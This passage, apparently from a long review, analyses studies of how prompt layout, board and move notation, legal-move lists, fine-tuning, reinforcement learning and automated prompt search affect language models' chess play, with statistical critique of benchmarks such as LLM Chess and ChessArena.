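The test positions came from about 6,000 slow games between people on Lichess, 500 games between different levels of Stockfish and 300 games by GPT-3.5 models. The researchers took one random position from each game, no earlier than turn 3, and asked for the next move at temperature 1. They measured how often the move was illegal and, for legal moves, the regret according to Stockfish 16.

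They compared regret only on positions where no prompt in the comparison had produced an illegal move. This made the figures comparable, but it removed many of the hardest positions and kept many where every prompt led to a nearly perfect move. Differences in regret therefore probably understate differences in strength.

### Before fine-tuning

Among the prompts that almost always produced a validly written chess move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to slightly more than 25%. With about 6,800 positions, the margin of error on each figure is at most about one percentage point, so chance cannot explain that range. The move-by-move prompts led to more illegal moves and worse legal ones.

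Some small changes of wording had large effects within the one-block group. Repeating the instruction after the game record, with the sentence "Output your move in algebraic notation without commentary," greatly improved the results. Removing the 2000 Elo rating, however, changed little. Telling the model that it was playing White also changed little, although this was false for half the positions.

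This improvement fits poorly with the idea that chat models play best when the prompt looks like a PGN file, because the added sentence separates the game record from the answer. But in a chat prompt, the end of the user's message already separates them, so another sentence may do little further harm while making the task clearer.

Adding sample outputs made the results much worse, whereas Dynomight's three examples had greatly improved GPT-4o's play. Dynomight's examples paired a game record with a move, but these sample outputs were only the moves `Bb3`, `O-O` and `aRxd3#`. The last isn't correct SAN, which would be `Raxd3#`. This error may have encouraged faulty answers, though the researchers did not test a corrected version.

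The model also did much better in games between strong players (rated at least 1800 on Lichess) than in games between weak ones (below 1400). The researchers interpret this to mean that the model imitates the level of play in the game record, which fits Carlini's and Karvonen's results. But strong and weak players also reach different positions, some of which may be easier to play. Carlini's absurd games avoided this problem.

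For comparison, the researchers gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a PGN with a header much like Acher's, except that the result line always gave the win to the model's side. The model made illegal moves in about 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black. If errors were independent, a model with a 0.25% rate of illegal moves would get through 40 moves without one about 90% of the time, compared with 13% for a model with a 5% rate. The legal moves from the best chat prompts and the completion model were much closer in quality. The researchers could not confidently distinguish their mean regret on the positions that remained in the comparison.

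### After fine-tuning

The researchers then used a method called best-of-N to fine-tune a separate copy of gpt-3.5-turbo for each prompt. Normally, this means generating several answers to each question and training the model on the best one.

The wording of the system message had mattered a great deal before training, but it mattered little afterward, as the differences within the one-block group largely disappeared. The five models fine-tuned on these prompts also tended to choose the same moves, which suggests that they had converged on the same way of playing.

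The gap between the two layouts remained after fine-tuning. On a chart of illegal moves, the fine-tuned models formed two clusters, one for each group of prompts. The same pattern was less clear in regret. The move-by-move models also agreed less with each other. They matched the moves of the fine-tuned one-block models less often than the untuned gpt-3.5-turbo did with one-block prompts, so fine-tuning had evidently not taught them to play like the one-block models.

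The system messages also differed, since most move-by-move prompts told the model to play against the user instead of giving advice as a tutor. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because one pair of move-by-move prompts used nearly the same tutor message, and fine-tuning had removed most of the effect of wording in the other group.

No fine-tuned chat model matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at playing legal moves. This counts against the second-hand claim, mentioned earlier, that 100 examples could bring the chat version of GPT-3.5 to the same level. The researchers conclude that either the chat format or chat training hurt performance under all their prompts. The completion model's prompt also included a header that the chat prompts lacked, but the earlier tests of headers suggest that this made little difference.

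### Objections from commenters

One commenter thought the original title claimed too much, because the model might just have needed more training and the result might be specific to GPT-3.5 and chess. GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in exactly this notation, so another format might make it play worse. GPT-4 similarly seems less capable when it has to write in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The commenter proposed a narrower title, which the post now has.

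The same commenter asked for details that the post had left out:

- the number of training examples, and the number of answers from which the researchers chose each one
- whether they had tried different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data
- whether they had repeated each training run, since results can vary from run to run
- whether training on known good moves would give the same result, in case the move-by-move model had simply produced few good answers to learn from

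The commenter also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a light version of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Full fine-tuning might have closed the gap, but OpenAI's customers could not try it. Another commenter pointed out that small changes in a training setup often have large effects unrelated to format, and thought a serious effort at fine-tuning could still bring out more ability than one at prompting.

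An unlucky training run is probably not the cause, because in the study five one-block models trained separately ended up playing alike, and the move-by-move models stayed in the worse cluster. The training was also strong enough to remove large differences between one-block prompts.

But the one-block models had less to learn. They needed to ignore some differences in wording, while the move-by-move models had to connect a different layout to what they knew about chess. The training may have been long enough for the first task but far too short for the second, and the researchers did not test whether the gap shrinks with more data. The concern about too few good answers is also hard to settle. The researchers say they kept the training data constant, which would rule it out, but best-of-N normally uses the model's own answers, which would have differed between prompts.

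In the study, one round of fine-tuning removed the effect of wording but not the effect of splitting the game into messages. This shows that a fine-tuned score under one format doesn't set an upper limit on a model's ability.

### FEN and PGN after reinforcement learning

A later study, *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, found that the choice between FEN and PGN made almost no difference. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score for each of its attempts at a task.

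1. The prompt gave a puzzle position as a FEN, listed the legal moves in SAN, reminded the model how the pieces move and asked it to reason before answering.
2. The model wrote eight answers.
3. A chess network estimated the chance of winning after each chosen move, and this estimate was the main part of the reward.
4. The training algorithm made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

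The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B in this way for 150 steps on 19,200 positions. They tested the models on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move was right. They repeated the training with a PGN instead of the FEN, and with both together. All three versions performed about equally well.

Both formats may have performed alike because the models got little from either and relied mainly on the list of legal moves. In a separate test, the researchers gave the untrained models a FEN and one to five moves and asked for the resulting FEN. None of the models got a single answer right. A model that can't update a position after a few moves is unlikely to reconstruct one from a full game record, and it may not get much from a FEN either.

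An answer from one of the trained Qwen2.5-7B models fits this explanation. In this position, White's queen on e5 can take an undefended rook on d4:

```
6k1/1r3p2/4p1p1/3pQ2p/3r3P/8/5PP1/6K1 w - - 2 35
```

The model's answer referred to two queens, although there is only one. It grouped `Qxd4`, which wins the rook, with the "more defensive moves" and chose `Qxd5`, which loses the queen for a pawn, describing it as the most aggressive and threatening move. The model seems to have identified `Qxd5` as a capture without checking what it captured or whether Black could recapture.

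Without the list of legal moves, neither model learned anything meaningful. This may be partly because an untrained model makes so few legal moves. In tests by Dionisopoulos and colleagues, a closely related Qwen model made a legal move only 8% of the time. At that rate, about half of all groups of eight answers would contain no legal move, leaving little to reward.

### SAN against UCI

Move notation also mattered in the reinforcement-learning study. Both models learned with SAN but did much worse when the researchers switched to UCI. The researchers suspect that SAN was more common in the training data.

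Another explanation is that SAN gives more information about each move. In one of the study's sample positions, White can mate with a queen move from g6 to g7. The SAN list gives this move as `Qg7#`, which names the piece and marks the checkmate, while UCI would give it as `g6g7`. Other SAN entries mark checks and captures. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, chose `Qg7#` after training, even though its reasoning placed the black king in the centre when it was in the corner. It may have chosen the move only because of the `#`, as with zswitten's prompt.

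To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have removed the `x`, `+` and `#` signs from the SAN list. The entries would still name the pieces, so a further test could add the piece's letter to each UCI move. The result shows that SAN works better than UCI for weak models choosing from a list, but without such tests it doesn't show that familiarity is the reason.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues later trained a model that had neither of these aids. They gave Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct a diagram of the board, asked for moves in UCI and provided no list of legal moves. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on 120 million tokens, mostly best moves and short sequences of best moves for both sides. The table shows the results on 400 positions. The rank covers only legal moves and runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so random legal moves would average about 0.5.

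| Model | Legal moves | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct, untrained | 8% | 0.56 |
| After fine-tuning | 54% | 0.58 |
| After reinforcement learning | 98% | 0.83 |
| gpt-oss-120b, for comparison | 94% | 0.66 |

A model of this size can therefore be trained to overcome both UCI notation and the lack of a list. The difference from the earlier study probably came mainly from the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, since both studies used similar numbers of examples for reinforcement learning (16,384 here and 19,200 there). Even a version fine-tuned on only 15 million tokens, mainly best moves, reached 93% legal moves after reinforcement learning. The earlier study also fine-tuned its models first, on about 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3, but this did not raise the level they reached.

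The legality figure needs some caution, because a model can raise it by favoring moves that are likely to be legal. In the final model, 22% of moves were edge-pawn advances or short king and rook moves, compared with 6% before training. In a smaller run that trained only on choosing a move, reinforcement learning raised legality from 34% to 82%, but 55% of the moves were of this kind, and the average rank fell from 0.63 to 0.52. The final model's higher rank shows that it had learned more than to favor these moves.

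Dionisopoulos and colleagues did not train a version with SAN, which might have done even better. The similar scores for their three board formats, described earlier, came from the untrained model, which was too weak for a real difference to show clearly. Their work shows that training can overcome a model's poor initial results with UCI, but not whether the board format would have mattered after training.

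### Learning from positions or from games

Junkin and Nathanson trained their models for much longer, 200,000 steps, and found a large advantage for FEN. But their small FEN and PGN models also differed in training data and attention. A third model, based on Llama, could attend only to earlier tokens, like the PGN model, so comparing these two removes the difference in attention.

| | Small model, PGN | Small model, FEN | Llama, FEN |
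|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 million | 50 million | 1.3 billion |
| Attention | Backwards only | Whole input | Backwards only |
| Moves to learn from | Both players' moves in engine games | Stockfish's best moves | Stockfish's best moves |
| Found Stockfish's move | 40% | Over 60% | About 58% |
| Estimated Elo | 2000, as White only | 2680 | 2630 |

Llama came close to the small FEN model despite its restricted attention, so attention alone probably doesn't explain the PGN model's weakness. But Llama was 26 times larger, had already been trained on ordinary text and received a list of legal moves. Junkin and Nathanson did not train Llama on PGN, which would have been the most direct comparison.

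The training data may explain much of the gap. In the PGN games, White was always Stockfish at full strength, while Black was one of several engines rated from 1200 to 3100. The PGN model therefore learned to predict many weak moves for Black. It lost every game as Black, and its rating over both colours was 1301. Its rating of 2000 comes from games as White, while the other two models' ratings come from games as both colours.

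Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master* how much training data can matter even when the format stays the same. They fine-tuned open-llama-3B, a general language model, on FENs with Stockfish's best moves. Adding positions from later in the game raised its rating by 350 points, about half the difference between Junkin and Nathanson's FEN and PGN models. The final model reached a rating of 1788 when allowed up to ten attempts to produce a legal move.

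Zhang and colleagues argue that FEN suits language models better than PGN because a good move depends on the current position, and because a PGN grows longer as the game goes on while a FEN doesn't. Both points are reasonable, but the researchers did not train a PGN version, so their result shows only that a language model can learn to play well from FEN, not that it learns better from FEN than from PGN.

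### Why the studies disagree

The GPT-3.5 study and the reinforcement-learning study compared different prompt formats. In the GPT-3.5 study, the gap that remained after training was between putting the game in one message and splitting it across many. The reinforcement-learning study put the FEN, the PGN or both into a single prompt and found that they worked equally well. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because no model in the later studies had to learn from a game split across messages.

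The models also started with different abilities. GPT-3.5 could already play reasonable chess from a move list, so an unsuitable layout could make it play below its ability. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B had little chess skill, and the two board formats may have given equal results because neither model could use them well. The equal results are therefore weak evidence about stronger models. In *ChessArena*, for example, o3 chose far better moves from a FEN than from a conversational history, although the history also split the game into messages.

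The amount and kind of training probably matter too, but perhaps more for some format effects than others. A model can learn the UCI spelling of moves with practice, after which the notation adds little difficulty. With a move list, the model still has to work out the position in every game, even if it knows the notation well. Walker and Lyons found that larger networks did this better on human games, so how much PGN weakens play may depend on a model's size as well as its training. This would fit Junkin and Nathanson's result with a small PGN model, but differences in the training data make it impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from tracking the board.

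To find out which format effects training removes, researchers could take one model that already plays well and fine-tune separate copies on a FEN, a move list in one message, and the same moves in separate messages. All copies would use the same positions and target moves, with several amounts of training and repeated runs. If a gap between formats shrank towards zero with more examples, it would reflect a lack of practice, but if it levelled off before then, it would show a lasting disadvantage of the format. None of these studies ran this experiment, and none fine-tuned one of the much stronger models of 2026.

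## Format ablations in full-game benchmarks

Fine-tuning shows what a model can learn from a format, but most benchmarks prompt a model without training it further. To measure how a prompt affects play over whole games, an experimenter can change one part of it and play the games again with the same model and opponent. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) compared ten versions of one setup this way.

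### A turn in LLM Chess

In *LLM Chess*, the model normally plays Black and has to ask for the information it needs.

1. The harness opens a new conversation. It tells the model that it is a professional chess player and offers three actions.
2. The model can send `get_current_board`, and the harness returns a board drawn with Unicode chess symbols, which have a separate character for each kind of piece and colour.
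3. The model can send `get_legal_moves`, and the harness returns every legal move in UCI notation.
4. The model sends `make_move` followed by a move such as `e7e5`, which ends the conversation.

The first message doesn't contain the position, so a model that moves without asking for anything is guessing. The harness starts over each turn, with no record of the earlier moves or the model's plans. A model forfeits after three unusable replies in a row or ten exchanges without a move. The game is a draw if neither side has won after 100 moves each.

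The opponent in the ablations played random legal moves. Even so, of the 44 models in the main ranking, only reasoning models scored above 50%.

### Scores from 30 games

Kolasani and colleagues ran the ablations on Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, reasoning models from xAI and OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. Each model played 30 games under each prompt. The table gives their game scores.

| Prompt | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
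|---|---|---|
| Default (Unicode board and legal-move list on request) | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| ASCII board on request | 63.3% | 88.3% |
| FEN on request | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN on request, no legal-move list | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Legal-move list always in the prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Board and list in the prompt, moving is the only action | 71.7% | 96.7% |
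| Default, with earlier moves added | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Board, list and earlier moves in the prompt, moving is the only action | 66.7% | 95.0% |
| Default, but the model plays White | 78.3% | 83.3% |

Kolasani and colleagues write percentage-point changes as percentages. For example, the 15% that o4-mini gained from the ASCII board is a rise from 73.3% to 88.3%, a relative gain of about 20%.

With 30 games, chance can move a score a long way. If every game ends in a win or a loss, the standard error of a score near 70% is about 8 points:

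```
√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.084
```

Both models drew often, which reduces the standard error. Kolasani and colleagues also report larger sets of games under the default prompt, and their percentages imply that o4-mini won 32 games, drew 41 and lost 1, while Grok won 10, drew 41 and lost 1. At those draw rates, the standard error for 30 games is between 4 and 5 points.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score. For scores near 70%, the 95% margin on the difference is about 23 percentage points if there are no draws, or about 13 if draws are as common as in the larger sets. The margin is narrower for scores close to 100%.

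Four changes exceed the margin of error even if no games were drawn: o4-mini's gains from FEN, from always having the list in the prompt and from having moving as the only action, and Grok's loss without the list. Three more exceed it only if draws were common: o4-mini's gain from the ASCII board, and Grok's gains from seeing earlier moves and from playing White. These three are less secure, since chance alone would put about one of the table's 18 possible comparisons outside the margin. The remaining differences could all be due to chance.

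In the larger sets, neither model forfeited a game through illegal moves or unusable replies. A better prompt could therefore raise their default scores only by turning draws into wins. If o4-mini lost none of its 30 games, a score of 73.3% means 14 wins and 16 draws, and 95.0% means 27 wins and 3 draws. Under the default prompt, 28% of its games in the larger set reached the move limit and 18% ended in stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. So o4-mini's main problem was failing to checkmate an opponent that played at random. The format change might matter more or less against a stronger opponent. Kolasani and colleagues also tested models against a chess engine, but they ran the ablations only against the random player.

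### Unicode, ASCII and FEN

The board format made a large difference to o4-mini and almost none to Grok. The clearest result for o4-mini was a 21.7-point gain when a FEN replaced the Unicode board. Replacing the Unicode board with an ASCII board, drawn with letters and dots like the one shown earlier, gained 15 points. The 6.7-point difference between the ASCII board and the FEN is within the margin of error, so the test doesn't show that the FEN is better.

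The gain may occur because letters are far more common than chess symbols in descriptions of positions. A tokeniser may also split a rare symbol into several tokens. Kolasani and colleagues didn't test either explanation. FEN also gives castling and en passant rights, but these should seldom decide a game against an opponent that plays random moves.

The three formats also overlapped. Whenever a model tried an illegal move, the error message included the position as a FEN, regardless of the format being tested. A model that tried an illegal move because it misread the Unicode board therefore got a second description of the position. This may have made the difference between the formats look smaller than it is.

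Grok may have changed so little because reading the board was not its main difficulty. In the larger set, 63.5% of its games reached the move limit. More time to plan evidently helped, since its score rose from 58.7% to 86.4% at high reasoning effort with the same Unicode board.

### Asking for information or receiving it

Both models scored higher when the harness put the board and the list of legal moves in the prompt and made moving the only available action. The gain was 23.3 points for o4-mini and 10 for Grok, although Grok's could be due to chance. Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble choosing actions.

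Invalid actions can't explain this, since neither model forfeited a game in the larger sets. They may have moved without first asking for the list, in which case the new prompt gave them more information as well as a simpler task. Or the exchange of messages may have distracted them from the position. To separate the two explanations, the harness could require the model to request both the board and the list before every move. The model would then have the same information as in the simplified prompt but still go through the exchange.

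Many other models failed at the required reply format before their chess skill could decide the game. Failures to follow instructions ended 71.9% of games for the average non-reasoning model in the main ranking and 24.4% for the average reasoning model. Across models, 62% of errors were replies that the harness couldn't read as an action, and 38% were illegal moves.

Another experiment shows how many points a model can lose through such failures. Kolasani and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini each propose a reply, then had another GPT-4.1 series model combine the proposals into one. The score against the random player rose from 32.3% for DeepSeek-R1 alone to 62.9% for the group. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41.9% to 78.9%. All the groups' games ended normally, compared with 62% of the games DeepSeek-R1 played alone and 74% of Gemini's. A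 group of only GPT-4.1 mini models never beat the random player, so the extra points probably came from good moves that the reasoning models had found but failed to submit correctly.

### Adding the earlier moves

*LLM Chess* leaves the game's history out of the prompt because a chess engine can choose a move from the position alone. In early trials, adding the history also lengthened the prompt and made some models worse at following instructions. For the ablation, Kolasani and colleagues put a numbered list of all earlier moves, in UCI notation, before the instructions.

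Grok's score rose by 13.3 points and o4-mini's by 3.3. When the prompt already contained the board and the list, and moving was the only action, adding the history lowered both scores slightly, but chance could easily explain drops of that size.

Blunders changed much more. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the model's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. They calculated that chance from Stockfish's evaluation in centipawns, using a formula from Lichess:

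```
Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))
```

When the prompt included the earlier moves, o4-mini's blunders fell from 11.2% of its moves to 1.6%, and Grok 3 Mini's fell from 9.1% to 3.5%. Each rate probably comes from more than a thousand moves, so a drop as large as o4-mini's is very unlikely to be chance. Grok's starting rate is less certain, because an earlier preprint by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues gave 13.6% for Grok 3 Mini at low effort and 9.1% for a Grok 3 Mini whose effort they did not state. If 13.6% is the right baseline, Grok's drop was about 10 points, close to o4-mini's.

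Oddly, o4-mini made far fewer blunders but hardly scored better. The formula may explain part of this. It gives a 97.5% chance of winning for an advantage of 1,000 centipawns and 86% for an advantage of 500, so a model that is far ahead can lose a rook without the move counting as a blunder. It can also fail to find checkmate for 50 moves without blundering. A stalemate loses half a point but adds only one blunder to the total. The history may have helped o4-mini keep its pieces but not finish the game.

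The current board already determines which moves are good, so it is unclear why the history prevents blunders. The move list, written in ordinary letters, may have given o4-mini a second description of a position it had trouble reading in Unicode, or it may have let the model infer its earlier plan. Adding the history to the FEN prompt would help separate these explanations, because o4-mini seemed to have little trouble with FEN.

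The opponent may also affect how much the move history helps. *ChessArena* adds the last ten moves to its FEN prompts because, without them, games between language models often ended in a draw by fivefold repetition. Such draws almost never happened in *LLM Chess*, probably because its random opponent seldom moves back and forth between the same squares. An ablation against a random player could therefore miss one of the main benefits of including the history.

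In *ChessArena*'s full games, four models played with a legal-move list, both with FEN and with a conversation that gave only the move history. Ratings were 143 points higher with FEN for Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, 116 for DeepSeek-V3 and 29 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 13 points lower for GPT-4.1. The margins of error are too wide for any of these differences to be clear. The earlier test on 1,000 fixed positions gives better evidence that reasoning models need the position.

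### Lists of legal moves

Kolasani and colleagues switched to FEN to test models without a legal-move list, because a player needs to know castling and en passant rights to work out every legal move, and the board alone doesn't show them. The right comparison is therefore the FEN prompt with a list. Without the list, Grok dropped 26.7 points and o4-mini dropped 8.3, which Kolasani and colleagues round to about 30% and 10%.

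The main text of *LLM Chess* instead compares the results without a list to the default Unicode score, and so mistakenly reports that o4-mini improved without the list. The score rose because switching to FEN helped o4-mini more than removing the list hurt it. The appendix makes the correct comparison, as did the main text of the earlier preprint.

Grok scored below 50% without a list, so it lost at least eight more games than it won. A random player rarely gives checkmate, so most of those losses were probably forfeits for illegal moves. The 8.3-point drop for o4-mini is too small to distinguish from chance.

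*ChessArena*'s 1,000 positions allow a more precise comparison of more models. The table shows how many percentage points each rate changed when the FEN prompt included a list.

| Model | Legal moves | Top-three moves |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | +1.6 | −3.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | +9.1 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.9 | −2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +17.5 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | +25.6 | +7.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | +25.9 | −3.4 |
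| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +29.7 | +9.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +31.2 | +7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +86.4 | +11.3 |

The list helped most models play legal moves and choose better ones. With the list, Qwen3-8B's share of legal moves rose from 9.8% to 96.2%, but it still chose a top-three move slightly less often than a random player would.

The share of top-three moves fell slightly for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 when the prompt listed the legal moves. Each drop is within the margin of error, but Dynomight also reported in 2024 that such a list made play worse, perhaps by distracting a model that didn't need it. That explanation doesn't quite fit GPT-4.1, because over a quarter of its moves were illegal without the list.

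In *ChessArena*, five models played full games both with and without the list, and all five also had higher ratings with it, by 37 to 203 points. Each model's two confidence intervals overlap, but if the list had no effect, all five ratings would rise only about one time in 32.

### The result from ChessBench

According to a summary of *ChessBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' chess, a legal-move list had a much larger effect, raising a Claude Opus model's rate of legal moves from 8% to 73%. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the summary during a conversation with a blogger, jonathan (2026), who posted it in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*. The summary doesn't identify the version of Opus, the positions or the prompts, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

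The summary presents the result as the decisive test of its claim that language models lose track of the board, but it also says the model may instead track the board correctly and have trouble working out the legal moves. Neither explanation accounts for the 27% of moves that were still illegal when the prompt listed the legal moves, since the model only had to copy one. Some of those replies may have broken the answer format. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* prompted models with FENs and required JSON answers. In that study, 14.4% of a Claude Opus model's answers did not contain a validly written move, compared with 0.07% for GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort.

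The starting figure of 8% is even harder to explain as a lack of chess ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, made legal moves in 68.4% of *ChessArena*'s positions without a list. *ChessBench*'s own results for other models also look very different. Claude Fable 5, for example, had a coherence score of 0.764, which is the share of legal moves multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. If a game has 40 moves and errors are independent, less than 1% of its moves were illegal. The Opus test may have used an old model, unusual positions or a prompt that often led to unreadable replies. The coherence scores may also come from games in which the models had a list.

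### Do newer reasoning models depend less on format?

No full-game benchmark published in 2026 seems to have repeated these ablations on newer reasoning models. Recent harnesses tend to combine formats, so their results can't show what each one adds.

According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), Kaggle's Game Arena, a competition run with Google DeepMind, gives models both FEN and PGN but no list of legal moves. In *LLMs and path autonomy*, GPT-5.5 played two games against Claude Opus 4.8 with a FEN and the full move history in UCI. GPT-5.5 won the first in 39 moves, and Opus won the second when GPT-5.5 ran out of tokens. A single move took up to about 25,000 output tokens, which leaves ample room to work around an awkward format.

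Another programmer, in *A Harness for LLM Chess*, blames bad prompting for most of the models' weak play. That harness sends the current board every turn, as *LLM Chess* can, but it also keeps each model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so a plan from move 8 is still there on move 12. This is a reasonable idea and goes further than adding a list of moves, but the programmer didn't compare it with a version that starts a new conversation each turn.

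In the older ablations, the effect of prompt format depends on which part of the prompt changes. Strong reasoning models probably depend less on a legal-move list. In *ChessArena*, o3 made legal moves 98% of the time without one, and the average quality of its moves was the same with or without the list, even when illegal moves counted as lost games. But o3 and the other reasoning models did much worse when they had to reconstruct the position from a conversation.

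Reasoning may also make up for an awkward board format. With the default Unicode board, o4-mini scored 70.9% at low effort in the larger set and 96.1% at high effort. With a FEN, it scored 95.0% at low effort. Changing the format therefore improved the score about as much as raising the effort from low to high, which took about eight times as many tokens per move. However, a score of 96.1% leaves almost no room for a better format to help. Testing whether high effort removes the effect of format would require repeating the Unicode and FEN games against an opponent that beats o4-mini about half the time.

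## What automated prompt search finds

The ablations in *LLM Chess* compared ten prompts that people had designed, but a program can try far more. In automated prompt optimization, an algorithm rewrites the instructions, picks few-shot examples or does both, and keeps the prompt that scores best on a set of training puzzles. The experimenter then tests that prompt on other puzzles. The model's weights do not change, so any gain comes from the text of the prompt.

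### How a search works

Lesort and colleagues write the goal as a formula:

```
p* = argmin over p of Σ ℓ( f(x; θ, p), y )
```

Here `x` is a position, `y` the correct move, `f` the model and `θ` its weights, which stay fixed. The loss `ℓ` is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, so `p*` is the prompt that leads to the fewest errors. No program can try every possible text, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they come up with candidates. One of them, *GEPA*, uses written comments on the model's attempts as well as scores:

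1. The target model answers a few training puzzles under the current prompt.
2. The scoring program labels each failure as unreadable, illegal, or legal but wrong, and adds advice. One of its comments begins, "The move was legal, but did not solve the tactic."
3. A second model, called the meta-model, reads the attempts and comments and rewrites the prompt.
4. The program scores the new prompt on training puzzles. It keeps prompts that do best on some of the puzzles, even if their average is lower, and develops these further.

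Lesort and colleagues compared GEPA with five other methods.

| Method | What it changes | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| BootstrapFewShot | Examples | Adds solved training puzzles to the prompt |
| BootstrapRandomSearch | Examples | Tries random sets of examples and keeps the best |
| COPRO | Instructions | Has the meta-model write variants, then refines the best |
| MIPROv2 | Both | Uses earlier scores to estimate which combinations are worth trying |
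| SIMBA | Both | Compares successes with failures and adds a rule or a solved example |
| GEPA | Both | Rewrites the prompt in response to comments |

The documentation for DSPy, a software library that includes these methods, describes COPRO as hill-climbing, or repeatedly making small changes and keeping those that raise the score.

### Earlier attempts

Dynomight chose examples by hand in 2024. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, used an automated search to adjust a soft prompt, which is a set of lists of numbers placed where the model would normally receive tokens. Because the search adjusts the numbers directly, they need not correspond to any real text. Nordby also supplied the players' Elo ratings as an input.

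With 512 such artificial tokens, the prediction loss of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on Lichess games fell from 2.99 to 0.99, so the typical probability it gave the correct next token rose from about 5% to 37%. But even the best-scoring model struggled to produce valid moves. Nordby suggests that the models had no significant hidden chess ability and that the search mostly improved surface features, such as the way moves are written.

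In *Trying out the GEPA prompt optimizer with chess puzzles*, the blogger kosti ran GEPA on gpt-4.1-mini with GPT-5 as the meta-model. After 40 minutes, GEPA returned a very long prompt with an explanation of each FEN field, an instruction to reconstruct the board, and the conditions for a legal capture, check or mate. The score hardly changed, but the trial used only five puzzles for training and five for validation. Each puzzle was worth 20 percentage points, so the trial was too small to detect a modest gain.

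### Eight models on 559 new puzzles

The October 2026 study by Lesort and colleagues is much larger. They split 1,118 Lichess puzzles evenly into training and test sets, matched by rating and number of moves. They ran each method three times on each of eight target models, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the meta-model. The one exception was SIMBA on Jev 1.13, because SIMBA has to vary the temperature and Jev has no temperature setting.

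Every prompt gave the position as a FEN with a list of legal moves. The search methods could change only the instructions and examples, not the board notation. A list of the moves played so far or a board diagram might have worked better for some models.

The table shows average puzzle accuracy on the test set. The "best search" column gives the method with the highest average for each model.

| Model | Original prompt | Best search | Extra puzzles solved | Significant gain | BootstrapFewShot |
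|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | 5.9% (SIMBA) | 0 | No | 5.0% |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% (GEPA) | 11 | Yes | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% (GEPA) | 11 | Yes | 9.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% (GEPA) | 4 | No | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% (GEPA) | 10 | Yes | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% (SIMBA) | 42 | Yes | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | No gain | 0 | No | 23.2% |
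| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.7% (SIMBA) | 5 | No | 28.9% |

Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one method, but Lesort and colleagues did not adjust their tests for the number of comparisons. They made 43 comparisons, excluding cases where a method never changed the prompt, and found 14 significant gains. If no method worked, we would expect about two by chance. Some of the gains must therefore be real, though the tests for each model share one baseline, so a baseline score that was low by chance could make several methods look effective at once.

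By a rough calculation from the published averages, after a strict correction for 43 comparisons, Flash Lite's gain would still be statistically significant, DeepSeek's would be close to the threshold, and Qwen's and Jev's would no longer be significant. Flash Lite's gain is also the least likely to result from chance making one of six methods look best, because four methods raised its accuracy to between 32% and 34%.

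Flash Lite ranked below Luna and Muse Spark before the search and above both after it. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found similar ranking changes outside chess and recommends optimizing the prompt for each model before comparing models for a particular application. *Game Arena* (2026) instead gives every model the same deliberately minimal chess prompt, so that results reflect the models' own abilities rather than prompt engineering. A shared prompt may suit some models better than others, while results from searched prompts depend on how well the search worked for each model.

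The search's effect was much smaller than some differences between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4% of the puzzles with the original prompt, so Flash Lite's gain closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two models.

### When examples lower the score

GPT-5.6 Luna lost 8.5 percentage points with BootstrapFewShot, more than any model gained. This method keeps the instruction unchanged and adds examples, about 16 judging by the length of the prompts. BootstrapRandomSearch also adds examples, but it compares different sets and returns the original prompt if none scores better. It returned the original prompt in all three runs on Luna.

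Reasoning may explain why the same kind of prompt helped Flash Lite and hurt Luna. Under the original prompt, Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per answer and Muse Spark about 8,200, while Flash Lite wrote 14. The examples show a position followed immediately by a move, which might lead a reasoning model to think less before answering. Comparing the length of Luna's answers with and without the examples would test this. However, not every model that answered briefly gained from the examples. GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse with them.

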